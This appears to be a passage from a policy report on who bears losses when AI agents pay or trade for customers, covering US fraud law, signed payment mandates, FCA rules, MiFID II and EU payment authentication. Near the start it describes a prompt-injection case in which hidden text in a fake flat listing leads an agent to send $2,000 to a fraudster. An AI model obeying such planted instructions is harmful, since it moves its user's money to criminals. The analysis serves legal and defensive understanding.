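If the agent had gone far beyond its instructions, for example by renting a flat for $9,000, the customer could say that they never authorised anything like it, and the outcome might change. But the cousin with the debit card and the business associate with the American Express card also went far beyond their instructions, and in both cases the person who handed over the card bore the loss.

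In the second version, a fraudster posts a fake listing with hidden text telling agents to pay by bank transfer to "secure" the flat. The agent follows this prompt injection and sends $2,000. Keverenge reports that OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, which may soon give fraudsters another way to reach such agents.

Existing law separates two kinds of fraud. If a fraudster obtains a password by deception and sends the money himself, the bank must refund the customer. If he persuades the customer to send it, the bank generally doesn't have to, because the customer initiated the transfer. A manipulated agent fits neither description well, because the fraudster never had the password but did control the software using it.

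The bank would say that the agent was the customer's tool and that the customer was, in effect, persuaded to pay. The customer would say that the fraudster initiated the transfer by taking over the tool. The customer's argument would be strongest if they had asked the agent only to compare flats, because nobody would have given it permission to pay. Here the customer did ask it to book and pay, so the bank will probably refuse a refund and may well win. If it wins, a customer whose agent paid for a fake listing would get nothing back, which is odd because someone who typed a password into a fake banking site would get most of their money back.

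With a credit card, it matters much less who was deceived, because the customer can dispute a charge for something the merchant never provided, such as a flat that doesn't exist. If the fraudster has disappeared, the merchant's bank may have to absorb the loss. For a purchase from an unfamiliar seller, it is therefore much safer to give an agent a credit card than a bank login.

The third version is the easiest. A thief breaks into the place where the agent stores its passwords, logs in to the bank and sends himself $2,000. The customer never gave the thief anything, so the transfer is unauthorised. A customer who reports it promptly loses at most $50.

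The customer's case is harder if a thief takes over their account with the AI company and tells the agent to pay. The bank sees the usual login from the agent the customer connected, so it could argue that the exclusion applies because the customer had furnished that agent with access. The customer should still win, because the thief gave the order and had no authority to do so, but the customer may need the AI company's records to prove it. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for all activity under their accounts, which may block a claim against OpenAI but does not release the bank from liability.

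ConductAtlas, a company that monitors platforms' terms, compared Visa, OpenAI, Stripe, Robinhood, PayPal and Coinbase and concluded that liability for unwanted agent purchases is not clearly divided among the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer. That is right about the first two versions but overstates the uncertainty about plain theft, where the old rules still give a fairly clear answer.

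### Signed mandates

Several companies want to settle such disputes with better evidence, mostly by using digital signatures. A customer's phone signs a piece of text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, applies this to the customer's instructions. If the customer is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the shopping cart, and the customer then signs the same cart. If the customer will be away, they sign conditions beforehand, such as the product, a maximum price and an expiry time. The agent also restates the request in its own words so the customer can check its interpretation before signing. A further record shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

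Visa and Mastercard announced their own programmes in 2025. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests to a merchant's website with a key that Visa recognises, so the merchant can tell it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and issues card tokens tied to a particular agent and to the customer's consent.

OpenAI has used a simpler method for checkout inside ChatGPT. Under its *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant's payment processor issues a single-use token with a maximum amount and an expiry time. OpenAI is not the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's copy of the specification treats refunds and chargebacks as part of "merchant-owned payments".

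| Scheme | What the signature or token fixes | Who signs or issues it | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, customer present | The exact cart and price | The merchant, then the customer | That the customer approved this purchase |
| AP2, customer away | Conditions such as a maximum price | The customer, beforehand | That the agent had permission within those conditions |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's request to a merchant | The agent | That a recognised agent sent the request |
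| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A card token for one agent | Mastercard | Which agent paid, and with whose consent |
| OpenAI's delegated payment | A maximum amount and an expiry | The merchant's payment processor | That the payment stayed within its limits |

Identifying the agent is useful even before any dispute, because merchants' fraud systems may otherwise mistake a legitimate agent for a criminal's bot and decline the purchase, a problem OpenAI acknowledges. Merchants can also use the identification to block agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines has said it will stop them from booking tickets and that Amazon already stops them from buying on its platform.

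### Would a mandate settle who pays?

Supporters of signed mandates sometimes suggest that they will settle liability. The $2,000 flat is a good test of this.

A mandate would help most against theft. If the bank required a signature from the customer's phone, a thief with only the password couldn't send the money. If the bank let the payment through anyway, the missing signature would be strong evidence for the customer. But if the thief also controlled the phone, the payment would carry a valid signature, and the customer would find it harder to prove that someone else made it. They would need further evidence of who was holding the phone, because the signature proves only which key approved the payment.

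How well a mandate protects the customer against the fake listing depends on how narrow it is. If the customer had signed a list of permitted booking sites, the bank could have blocked a transfer to a stranger. But a payment to the fraudster would have been within the terms of a mandate that said only "a flat, up to $2,000". Such a badly drafted mandate could leave a deceived customer worse off than having none, because the signature would become the bank's best evidence that the customer authorised the payment.

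In the case of the wrong Friday, a mandate that repeated "from next Friday" would be useless as evidence, because the two sides disagree about which date those words mean. A mandate with "arrival on 18 December" would show that the agent broke its instructions, but not who must repay the $2,000. The flat's owner could say they weren't responsible for the agent's mistake, and the AI company could cite its terms. If the agent had restated the request as "arrival on 11 December" and the customer had signed without reading it, the customer would almost certainly have to pay.

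No signature can show that the agent chose well. Suppose the agent had booked a damp basement flat beside a motorway, for the correct dates and within the price limit, when better flats cost less. Every record would be in order, and the customer would have no claim unless the listing had been misleading.

Card networks could attach liability rules to these records, as they already do with 3-D Secure, the system behind many banks' one-time codes. When a customer confirms an online purchase through 3-D Secure, the network's rules often move the cost of fraud from the merchant to the card issuer. A signed mandate could trigger a similar shift. But the rules bind only the network's members, mainly banks, and through them the merchants. They can determine which of these parties pays for a fraud, but not whether an AI company must pay for an agent's bad choice. They also can't override a customer's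 rights under Regulations E and Z.

Somebody would have to agree to cover the agent's mistakes. An AI company could guarantee purchases against clear breaches of the customer's signed conditions. If one purchase in 500 went wrong this way, with an average loss of $60, the guarantee would cost about 12 cents per purchase. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, according to Constantin, so it would have to fund the guarantee from another source. The main risk would be claims from customers who had just changed their minds, and a precise mandate would give the company a good basis for rejecting them.

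## The United Kingdom: authorisation, testing and the FCA's statement on agents

American regulators have left open whether a company needs a licence when its AI agent trades or pays for a customer. The FCA partly answered that question for Britain on 24 November 2026. Some companies that build agents will need authorisation, the British term for a financial licence, and banks and brokers remain responsible for agents they buy. The FCA did not offer to approve the agents themselves.

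### The regulators' statements

The FCA had already taken a joint position through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose other members are the Competition and Markets Authority, the data protection regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and what each regulator was doing about them. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers to set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

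One agent can concern several of these regulators at once. An agent that renews a customer's home insurance handles personal data, arranges a financial contract and may favour an insurer that pays its developer. The regulators marked the DRCF's March 2026 paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, as material for debate, not policy. Digital Watch's account of the paper, also titled *The future of agentic AI*, describes gaps that regulation by sector "was not built to address".

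The FCA's statement is a web page setting out its expectations, so it has less legal force than a rule. Albu reports that the FCA is already talking to companies that want to offer personal agents to British consumers and plans to update the page regularly.

### Which acts need authorisation

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business that carries on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption commits a criminal offence. Regulated activities include advising on investments, arranging deals in them and exercising discretion in managing them. Separate regulations cover payment services.

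The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A hypothetical savings assistant could acquire such powers one update at a time:

| What the assistant does | Activity that may need authorisation |
|---|---|
| Explains how tax-free savings accounts work | Probably none |
| Reads the user's balances at several banks | Account information, a type of payment service |
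| Tells the user that a particular fund would suit them | Financial advice |
| Finds the user a loan and passes on the application | Credit broking |
| Moves £200 a month out of the user's bank account | Payment initiation, another payment service |
| Picks investments and buys them without asking | Managing investments |

The details could change any of these answers, but the company could move from the first row to the last without launching a new product. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that a company may therefore have to repeat its legal assessment as it adds features. The FCA intends to keep assessing these services as they change. This improves on app review, which may miss a new model on the developer's server.

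A company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), the FCA's bluntest message to technology companies is that Parliament sets the boundary of regulation based on what a business does. Otherwise, any investment manager could drop its licence by describing its service as software.

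A general assistant that a customer links to a broker is harder to classify. Choosing what to buy looks like managing investments, but as in the United States, the developer could argue that it only sells a general tool. The FCA expects companies to work out such questions before launch and directs them to its pre-application support.

The FCA also accepts that the personal context available to a language model can complicate the law. A chatbot that compares two funds for someone it knows nothing about may be giving general information. If it knows the user's age, debts and savings, the same comparison can easily become advice. The FCA wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, and to back them with operational safeguards. A disclaimer alone would do little good if the agent then bought the fund.

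The FCA can intervene against unlicensed services and has promised to do so if necessary. Under the 2000 Act, a company that makes an agreement while carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation generally cannot enforce it against the customer, who can reclaim money paid under it and seek compensation for the loss. The customer could recover far more this way than through a claim under an AI company's terms, but would first have to show that the company needed authorisation.

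### Mills on delegation and the perimeter

The FCA's emphasis on agents that act matches the Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, delivered in July. The law firm Freshfields (2026) considers the shift from assistance to delegation to be the review's central insight. In Mills's words, AI becomes more significant when it moves "from supporting action to taking action".

People now tend to deal with their finances only occasionally, perhaps comparing savings accounts once a year. Mills expects financial services to become continuous and delegated, so an agent could compare rates every night and move the money whenever it finds a better one. The customer might earn more interest, but would no longer consider each move. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, concludes that this shift will require careful analysis of authorisation, outsourcing and accountability, particularly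 where agents act for firms or consumers.

Mills raised a problem with the regulatory perimeter that can arise before any money moves. According to Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review*, the FCA is considering whether some AI services are beginning to resemble regulated advice, guidance or distribution (selling other companies' products). An assistant that recommended the same savings account to a million people could influence the market more than most licensed advisers do, even if every user opened the account themselves. Freeths expects this to become an important debate.

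The November statement mostly explains the existing boundary. If the FCA concluded that an important kind of assistant fell outside it, the government and Parliament would have to change the law.

### The Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The Duty doesn't mention AI, but it fits agents fairly well because it concerns what happens to customers.

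Suppose a customer with £2,000 connects an agent to a broker that charges £5 a trade. If the agent trades 20 times a day, it spends £100 a day on fees and would use up the £2,000 in 20 trading days even if share prices never moved. The broker sees every order and collects the fees, so the harm is foreseeable by the end of the first day. The FCA could reasonably ask why the broker did not warn the customer or pause the connection.

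The Duty doesn't require firms to prevent every loss. A firm doesn't have to protect customers from risks that it reasonably believes they understood and accepted. But this defence is weaker when an agent makes the trades, because the customer may have accepted risk in general without knowing about the trade that lost the money.

Customers can't sue a firm simply for breaching the Duty. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order a firm to pay compensation. The Service mainly covers regulated firms, so a customer may be able to complain about the broker but not about the AI company that supplied the model.

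### Good and poor practice

The FCA also publishes examples of how firms handle AI well or badly. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, draws on the FCA's supervision, discussions with industry and testing programmes. The examples are meant to help firms apply the existing rules, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

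The FCA singled out "overreliance" on AI providers as a risk (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). This weakness is common, since most firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about outside systems. The FCA also urged firms to concentrate on consumer outcomes and resilience, the ability to keep a service running when something fails (Prickett, 2026, *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*). For a firm that rents its agent, resilience includes continuing to serve customers if the supplier withdraws the model.

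According to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026), at the end of November the FCA addressed good and poor practice with agents specifically and called for clear limits to protect consumers. In separate guidance for consumers, it described several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. It also encouraged people to check beforehand what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong.

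Examples of good practice aren't binding, but firms would be unwise to ignore them. Before the October paper appeared, Ropes & Gray (2026) expected it to become the FCA's practical benchmark. A firm that let an agent send unlimited sums to new recipients would now struggle to claim it had no warning.

### Named managers and "reasonable steps"

The FCA holds individuals responsible as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other authorised firms since 2019, a firm must record which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach.

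Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA has reminded firms that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, even when the AI comes from a supplier. The FCA expects a firm to understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. A manager who can't say whether an agent may pay a new recipient would not meet that expectation.

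An earlier case shows that "reasonable steps" can require more than accepting a supplier's word, even when the supplier belongs to the same group. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company had built and would run. Serious faults in the platform prevented many customers from using their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB obtained sufficient assurance that the supplier was ready.

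An AI supplier may change its product after a firm has checked it. For example, a supplier could replace the model behind a broker's investment agent on a Friday night without telling anyone, and by Monday evening the agent could have moved 60 cautious clients into volatile mining shares.

The manager responsible would have a decent defence if the contract required notice of any change and the broker had tested each notified version on the same set of client cases. The defence would be stronger if the broker's own system had also capped purchases of risky shares and an employee had stopped the agent that day, because the manager would then have prepared for this failure. A manager with only a letter promising that new versions would be "at least as safe" would be much closer to Abarca's position.

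If a small broker couldn't get notice of changes, the FCA could reply that the reasonable step was to keep the agent away from clients' money or limit it to proposing trades. That is harsh on small firms, but it is difficult to see a better answer, because their clients bear the same risk as a large bank's.

The threat of a fine gives managers a personal reason to ask difficult questions before a launch, but fines do not go to the customers who lost money. The senior managers regime does not cover executives at unauthorised AI companies, and as of 2025 it did not cover ordinary payment and electronic money institutions either. A start-up whose agent only makes payments could therefore be licensed and subject to the Consumer Duty without having a senior manager under the regime.

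### When the customer brings the agent

Some firms will deal with agents they never chose. IG Group, for example, is a London broker that already accepts outside agents. The FCA asks firms to prepare for such customers by working out how they would:

- recognise that they are dealing with an agent
- establish what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do
- support the customer if something goes wrong

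Its questions also include whether a firm should accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities the firm would take on by doing so.

These questions don't tell a bank what evidence of consent would be good enough, which is frustrating for the bank. But they rightly leave the decision to it, because it is the last company that can refuse the payment. The bank could use tiers here too, accepting a £40 electricity payment but contacting the customer before sending £4,000 to an unfamiliar wallet. If it refused every agent, customers might go back to sharing passwords, and the bank would then be unable to recognise the agents at all.

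The liabilities could be larger than in the United States. British banks must normally refund payments that the customer did not authorise. Since October 2024 they have also had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim.

A British customer who personally fell for a fake listing like the one for the holiday flat would probably get the money back. If the customer's agent fell for it, the bank could object that the scheme protects deceived consumers and that the fraudster deceived only the software. The customer could answer that lying to their tool is no different from lying to them. The customer's argument is better, because the scheme exists to make banks stop fraudulent transfers, but until the regulators or the ombudsman accept it, a bank can't be sure whether it would have to reimburse the customer.

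### Three ways to test and discuss agents

The FCA offers firms more help with testing than most regulators do. Its AI Lab, set up in October 2024, runs the programmes.

| Route | Who it is for | What a firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Sandbox | Firms still exploring and experimenting | Computing power, data and technical support |
| AI Live Testing | Firms ready to use an AI system in the market | Tailored help from FCA staff and a technical partner, Advai |
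| Agentic Policy Sprint (planned) | Firms, policymakers and technology providers | A chance to discuss with the FCA how agents fit into the market |

AI Live Testing comes closest to examining the product. A-Team Insight's *From AI Sprint to AI Live Testing* describes the original proposal as a 12-month pilot in which firms would try finished models in controlled market conditions. Applicants document the model, its risks, the human oversight and their controls. The programme then moves from a discovery phase to a review of the firm's evaluation framework, and finally to tests of the system.

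Professional Paraplanner's *FCA helps firms to test AI* (2025) lists seven firms in the first cohort, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. The second cohort had eight, according to Braidwood's (2026) guide to British AI regulation, written for the vendor Glacis. Fifteen firms is a small number for the size of the market, and several are large banks that can already afford good testing. Their experience may still help others, because the FCA drew on it for its paper on good and poor practice.

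Neither programme amounts to approval. A firm whose agent carries on a regulated activity still needs authorisation, however well the agent performs in a test. Lending Agent's *FCA AI strategy*, the documentation for a demonstration project in credit broking, describes the demo as "an evidence package, not a permission". Test results could strengthen an application for authorisation or help senior managers show that they took reasonable steps, but they would provide little evidence about a model that the supplier introduced a month later.

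An older programme, the Regulatory Sandbox, can go further by letting a start-up that needs a licence obtain a restricted authorisation to try its service on a limited number of real customers. This authorisation covers only a particular test, and the firm must have the restrictions lifted before it can offer the service widely.

The FCA announced the Policy Sprint without a date, though companies could already register their interest. It is likely to influence later guidance more than any single product. FIN.'s *FCA publishes AI sprint summary* (2025) reports that the FCA's AI sprint of January 2025 had 115 participants and ended in a summary of common themes.

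The FCA approves some financial products one by one. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, mentioned that it had just approved a Baillie Gifford fund whose units exist as blockchain tokens. Such a fund needs its own authorisation, and its documents set out what it may invest in. There is no equivalent process for an agent that chooses between such funds for a customer, even if the agent's choice matters more to the customer than the design of any single fund.

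### Rules without the word "AI"

The FCA has chosen not to write special rules for AI. Braidwood reports that in December 2025 Rathi ruled them out because the technology changes "every three to six months". Writing and consulting on a rule usually takes longer than that. Charltons Quantum's *United Kingdom FCA Outlines AI First Regulatory Strategy for Financial Services* describes Rathi's June speech as a move from relying solely on detailed rules towards competition, collaboration and oversight of the whole system.

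Existing duties apply to each new model from its first day. They also leave fewer loopholes, because a firm can't escape the Consumer Duty by arguing that its software doesn't meet some definition of AI. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) partly attributes British banks' lead in trialling customer-facing agents to the FCA's approach, including its testing schemes.

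In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. More than 75% of British financial firms were already using AI. The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and what it expects of senior managers. Ropes & Gray described the FCA's response up to June as "incremental".

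Firms have also asked for clarity, which was one of the main themes of the 2025 sprint. In April 2026 the DRCF acknowledged that the challenges posed by agents were outpacing existing oversight, and that firms wanted regulators to coordinate and wanted outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

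The FCA has since answered part of the criticism with its October paper and November statement. Firms now know that a supplier's label or involvement won't excuse them, but not how much testing is enough after a model changes, or what record would prove that a customer authorised an agent's payment. Because the duties are broad, a firm may learn the answers only when the FCA investigates a failure.

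Rathi's argument about speed is strong against rules that prescribe how to build or test a particular kind of model, but weaker against the rules that firms asked for, because these would depend on an agent's powers. The FCA could require a daily cap and a list of permitted recipients for any agent that sends money without a person's approval, and lighter controls for one that only prepares payments. Such a rule would not need rewriting when a better model came out. Firms might describe their agents as less autonomous than they are to get the lighter controls, so the FCA would have to check what each agent can do in a customer's account.

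## The European Union: algorithmic trading rules and Scalable Capital's open platform

The European Union has had detailed rules for software that trades since January 2018, when its main securities law, MiFID II, took effect. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Lawmakers wrote these rules for firms that run their own algorithms, but Scalable Capital, a German bank and broker, now takes orders prepared by AI agents that its customers choose. It is unclear how many of the rules apply to those agents.

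### What a Scalable customer still has to confirm

Scalable Capital (2026) opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other assistants on 25 August and says it is the first bank in Europe to do so. It has more than a million customers, who keep over €60 billion on the platform. To use the feature, customers switch it on, connect an agent through MCP and log in with two-factor authentication, which they must repeat at regular intervals.

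The customer also picks one of three access levels, according to onvista's *Agentic Investing* (2026), an article on a German finance site that carries affiliate links to Scalable.

| Action | What the agent can do | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading holdings, transactions and prices | Allowed at every level | Grant access |
| Watchlists and price alerts | Change them, with restricted or full access | Grant access |
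| Buying and selling | Prepare an order, with full access | Confirm it after a preview of the details and costs |
| Savings plans (regular automatic purchases) | Prepare or change a plan, with full access | Approve it before it takes effect |
| Deposits and withdrawals | Nothing | Make them on the website or in the app |

The chosen level applies to every connected agent and every available portfolio, so a customer can't limit one assistant to reading while another trades. Robinhood keeps an agent in a separate account but lets it trade without asking, whereas an agent on Scalable can propose selling everything a customer owns there, but the customer has to agree first.

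This is why it matters where the customer approves an order. If the customer types "yes" in a chat, the agent relays the answer, and a confused or manipulated agent could relay a "yes" that nobody gave. It can't do so if the customer approves the order on the broker's own screen. In late November, a Scalable Capital product page promised only that customers approve orders "prior to execution". By early December, another version of the page, Scalable Capital's *Agentic Investing*, placed the approval "in the Scalable App". That design is safer, though the new wording may only describe how the product already worked.

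The December page also warns that Scalable does not review or monitor the customer's agent. As at Robinhood, the customer bears the investment risk.

### What Article 17 and RTS 6 require

Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms that use algorithmic trading to have suitable trading limits, test and monitor their systems, and prevent them from sending erroneous orders or disrupting the market. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details and goes further on testing than the US Market Access Rule.

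Before a firm launches a trading algorithm, it must test the algorithm away from its live systems and check that it would keep working in a stressed market. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the launch. The firm must also set advance limits on how many securities the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and how many trading venues it can use.

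Once the algorithm is running, the firm's systems must block orders that are too large or too far from a set price. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. A limit like this might have stopped Knight's router long before the 45-minute mark. Staff must get an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must have a kill switch to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders, including those from clients.

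Each year the firm reviews its algorithms, its controls and its compliance with Article 17. Its risk managers write a validation report, which its internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

### How notification differs from approval

A firm that trades algorithmically must notify the regulator in its home country and the regulator of any trading venue where it does so as a member. The home regulator can then ask, at any time, for a description of the firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests. The trade association FIA lists the notification procedures of 17 national authorities.

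Article 17 does not require the regulator to examine an algorithm before it trades, or the firm to wait for a reply. RTS 6 requires approval, but from someone who works under the firm's own management. The yearly validation report stays within the firm unless the regulator asks for it.

Under this system, regulators know which firms to question, and a firm can correct a fault the same afternoon instead of waiting months for permission. But a regulator may not look closely at an algorithm until after it has caused damage. A broker could truthfully describe its algorithm as "notified to the regulator", but a customer could easily take this to mean that the regulator had tested it.

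### ESMA's guidance of February 2026

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national regulators. On 26 February 2026, six months before Scalable's launch, it published a non-binding briefing on how they should supervise algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). The briefing does not cover agents that retail customers connect to their accounts.

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA considers trading algorithmic even if a trader authorises each order, because the algorithm has still determined the parameters. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count, provided the execution isn't algorithmic.

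Suppose a Scalable customer asks an agent to invest €3,000 in a promising small company. The agent proposes 400 shares at €7.50, and the customer taps "approve". This looks like algorithmic trading on ESMA's reading, because the software chose the share, the price and the quantity. If the customer had specified all three, the agent would only have passed on the order.

One of Scalable's examples is harder to classify. A customer tells the agent to set the limit on a Siemens order 5% below the current asking price. The software calculates the price, but the customer has chosen the formula. ESMA probably didn't intend that calculation alone to count as algorithmic trading, because then an ordinary stop-loss order that follows a share price upwards might also count, and a great deal of retail trading would be algorithmic.

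General AI models also fit poorly with the testing rules described in the briefing. ESMA expects firms to test again after every material change, and suggests they consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside supplier. It warns that small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which a broker can't do for a model that an AI company updates on its own servers.

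European data on AI in trading, like the British survey, mostly concerns firms' own systems. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a presentation from March, covers 836 uses of AI, only ten of them in algorithmic trading. Firms classified 5% of the 836 uses as highly autonomous, with the human "out of the loop".

### Who has the duties when the customer brings the agent?

The duties could fall on the customer, on the broker or on nobody.

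| Possible answer | Text in favour | Text against |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | ESMA treats trading as algorithmic even if a person approves the order | Article 17 applies to an "investment firm" |
| The broker, because it executes the order | ESMA considers a firm that executes orders from another participant's algorithm to be trading algorithmically | ESMA's example involves two firms, and RTS 6 assumes that somebody can test the algorithm |
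| The broker, because it provides direct electronic access | Article 17(5) makes the provider responsible for its clients' compliance | This access means sending orders straight to a trading venue under the broker's trading code |
| Neither | An ordinary retail customer isn't a firm, and the broker neither chose nor runs the model | Brokers have general duties to control the orders they send |

The customer is the party least likely to need authorisation under MiFID II, because people who trade their own money are generally exempt. The law firms Hogan Lovells and Norton Rose Fulbright explain that this exemption ends if a trader uses high-frequency techniques, which involve sending very many orders or cancellations at great speed. An agent that waits for someone to pick up a phone is far too slow to count as high-frequency trading.

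Scalable's product also doesn't seem to fit the category of direct electronic access. Under the EU's detailed definition, the client must be able to decide the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market. A retail customer who confirms an order in an app doesn't have that control.

A much stronger argument is that the broker is responsible because it executes the order. ESMA says that if only one party is an investment firm, that firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6, and gives the example of an algorithm from an unauthorised company outside the EU. An American AI company's model connected to a Munich broker fits that example well.

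Taken literally, though, this would require Scalable to test ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and whatever model a customer runs on a laptop, and to test each again after a material change. Scalable could not do this and keep its platform open. The customer's confirmation may not exempt these models from testing, because the European Commission exempts algorithms only if they merely make investment decisions and their orders are then executed "by non-automated means and with human intervention". A Scalable customer intervenes by confirming the order, but the order is then transmitted automatically.

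Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer interviewed by Finance Magnates, thinks some agents could fall under the current algorithmic trading rules, for example if they are allowed to decide an order's price, quantity or timing. She also expects responsibility to fall on whoever has control and can prevent harm. On that principle, it would make sense to hold the broker to the parts of RTS 6 that concern orders, such as price limits, monitoring and the kill switch, but not those that require access to the model. ESMA could confirm this in a page of guidance.

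Brokers have some of these duties in any case. ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to have controls against erroneous orders, such as maximum order values and checks that the client has enough cash. Firms must also watch for market manipulation, and Aristidou says "The AI did it" does not excuse poor surveillance. The current law, in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, applies the EU's digital resilience rules to a firm's trading systems. Aristidou says brokers would need to assess the agent connection and its suppliers under those rules, which should help against outages and cyberattacks.

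So the order passes through several checks, but probably nobody has a duty under Article 17 to test the agent that created it. Before a retail customer buys a complex product such as a derivative without advice, the broker must ask about the customer's knowledge and experience. But a customer who answered well two years ago could now approve a derivative that an agent picked and that they don't understand.

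### Why the AI Act does not fill the gap

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans a few uses and puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" ones. In finance, the high-risk list covers assessing people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not include trading or payments.

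This choice reflects the Act's main focus on health, safety and fundamental rights. Someone who is refused a loan because of a model's error may lose access to something essential, while a customer whose agent buys bad shares loses money on a product they chose to use. That reasoning is less convincing if the agent manages most of a family's savings.

An agent that talks to customers may still come under the Act's transparency rules, which require providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Companies that develop general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, such as documenting the model. Neither set of rules requires anyone to check whether an agent trades sensibly.

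The position could change, because the European Commission reviews the high-risk list every year. National regulators are already concerned. *AI in capital markets*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists agentic AI in high-speed markets as a risk, along with retail investors who treat generative AI as a substitute for investment advice. But the Commission can add a use on its own only if it falls within an area already on the list. The closest area is access to essential services, and including share trading there would be a stretch, so the change might need new legislation.

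Even if the Act classed trading agents as high-risk, a regulator would not have to approve them. Providers of credit-scoring systems, which are classed as high-risk, check their own systems against the Act's requirements without an outside body. A trading agent under the same procedure would be better documented and tested, but its developer would still sign it off.

### Strong customer authentication

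EU law does more to keep a person involved in payments. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally use strong customer authentication when a customer goes online to view an account or make a payment. The customer must provide two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank must also tie the authentication to the exact amount and recipient.

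If an agent tries to send €900 to a landlord, the customer's phone displays the sum and the recipient and asks for a fingerprint. If a fraudster then tricks the agent into changing the recipient, the payment would need a new authentication. The customer can still approve a payment to a fake landlord. If the second factor is a code sent by text message, an agent that has the password and can read the messages might complete the check without the customer.

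Share orders are different, because the broker already holds the money and an order to buy shares isn't a payment order to the customer's bank. Scalable's confirmation of each trade is a separate safeguard that Article 17 does not require, so a broker could let agents trade without it and not breach that article. The broker would still have to tell the customer about costs, and whoever supplied the agent might need authorisation to manage portfolios.

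Banks can also skip strong authentication for some payments:

| Exemption | What an agent might do with it |
|---|---|
| Online payments of up to €30, until they reach a total of €100 or five in a row | Buy several small items without a prompt |
| Recipients on a list of trusted payees that the customer has authenticated | Pay a listed landlord, with no fixed limit on the amount |
| Repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient, after the first | Keep a subscription going |
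| Payments the bank or card company judges low-risk, up to €500 if its fraud rate is low enough | Make a larger purchase from a familiar shop |

The bank decides whether to use an exemption from strong authentication, so an agent can't rely on getting one. A bank that doesn't require strong authentication generally has to refund an unauthorised payment in full unless the customer acted fraudulently. The bank therefore has good reason to be careful with agents, though it could still argue that the customer had authorised the agent to pay.

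New rules may leave more room for payments without a person present. The European Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation in 2023, and the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The regulation does not yet apply. Under the Commission's proposal, a customer would authenticate once when giving a merchant permission to collect future payments, and the merchant could then collect them without a new check. Customers would have eight weeks to claim a refund, as they already do for direct debits.

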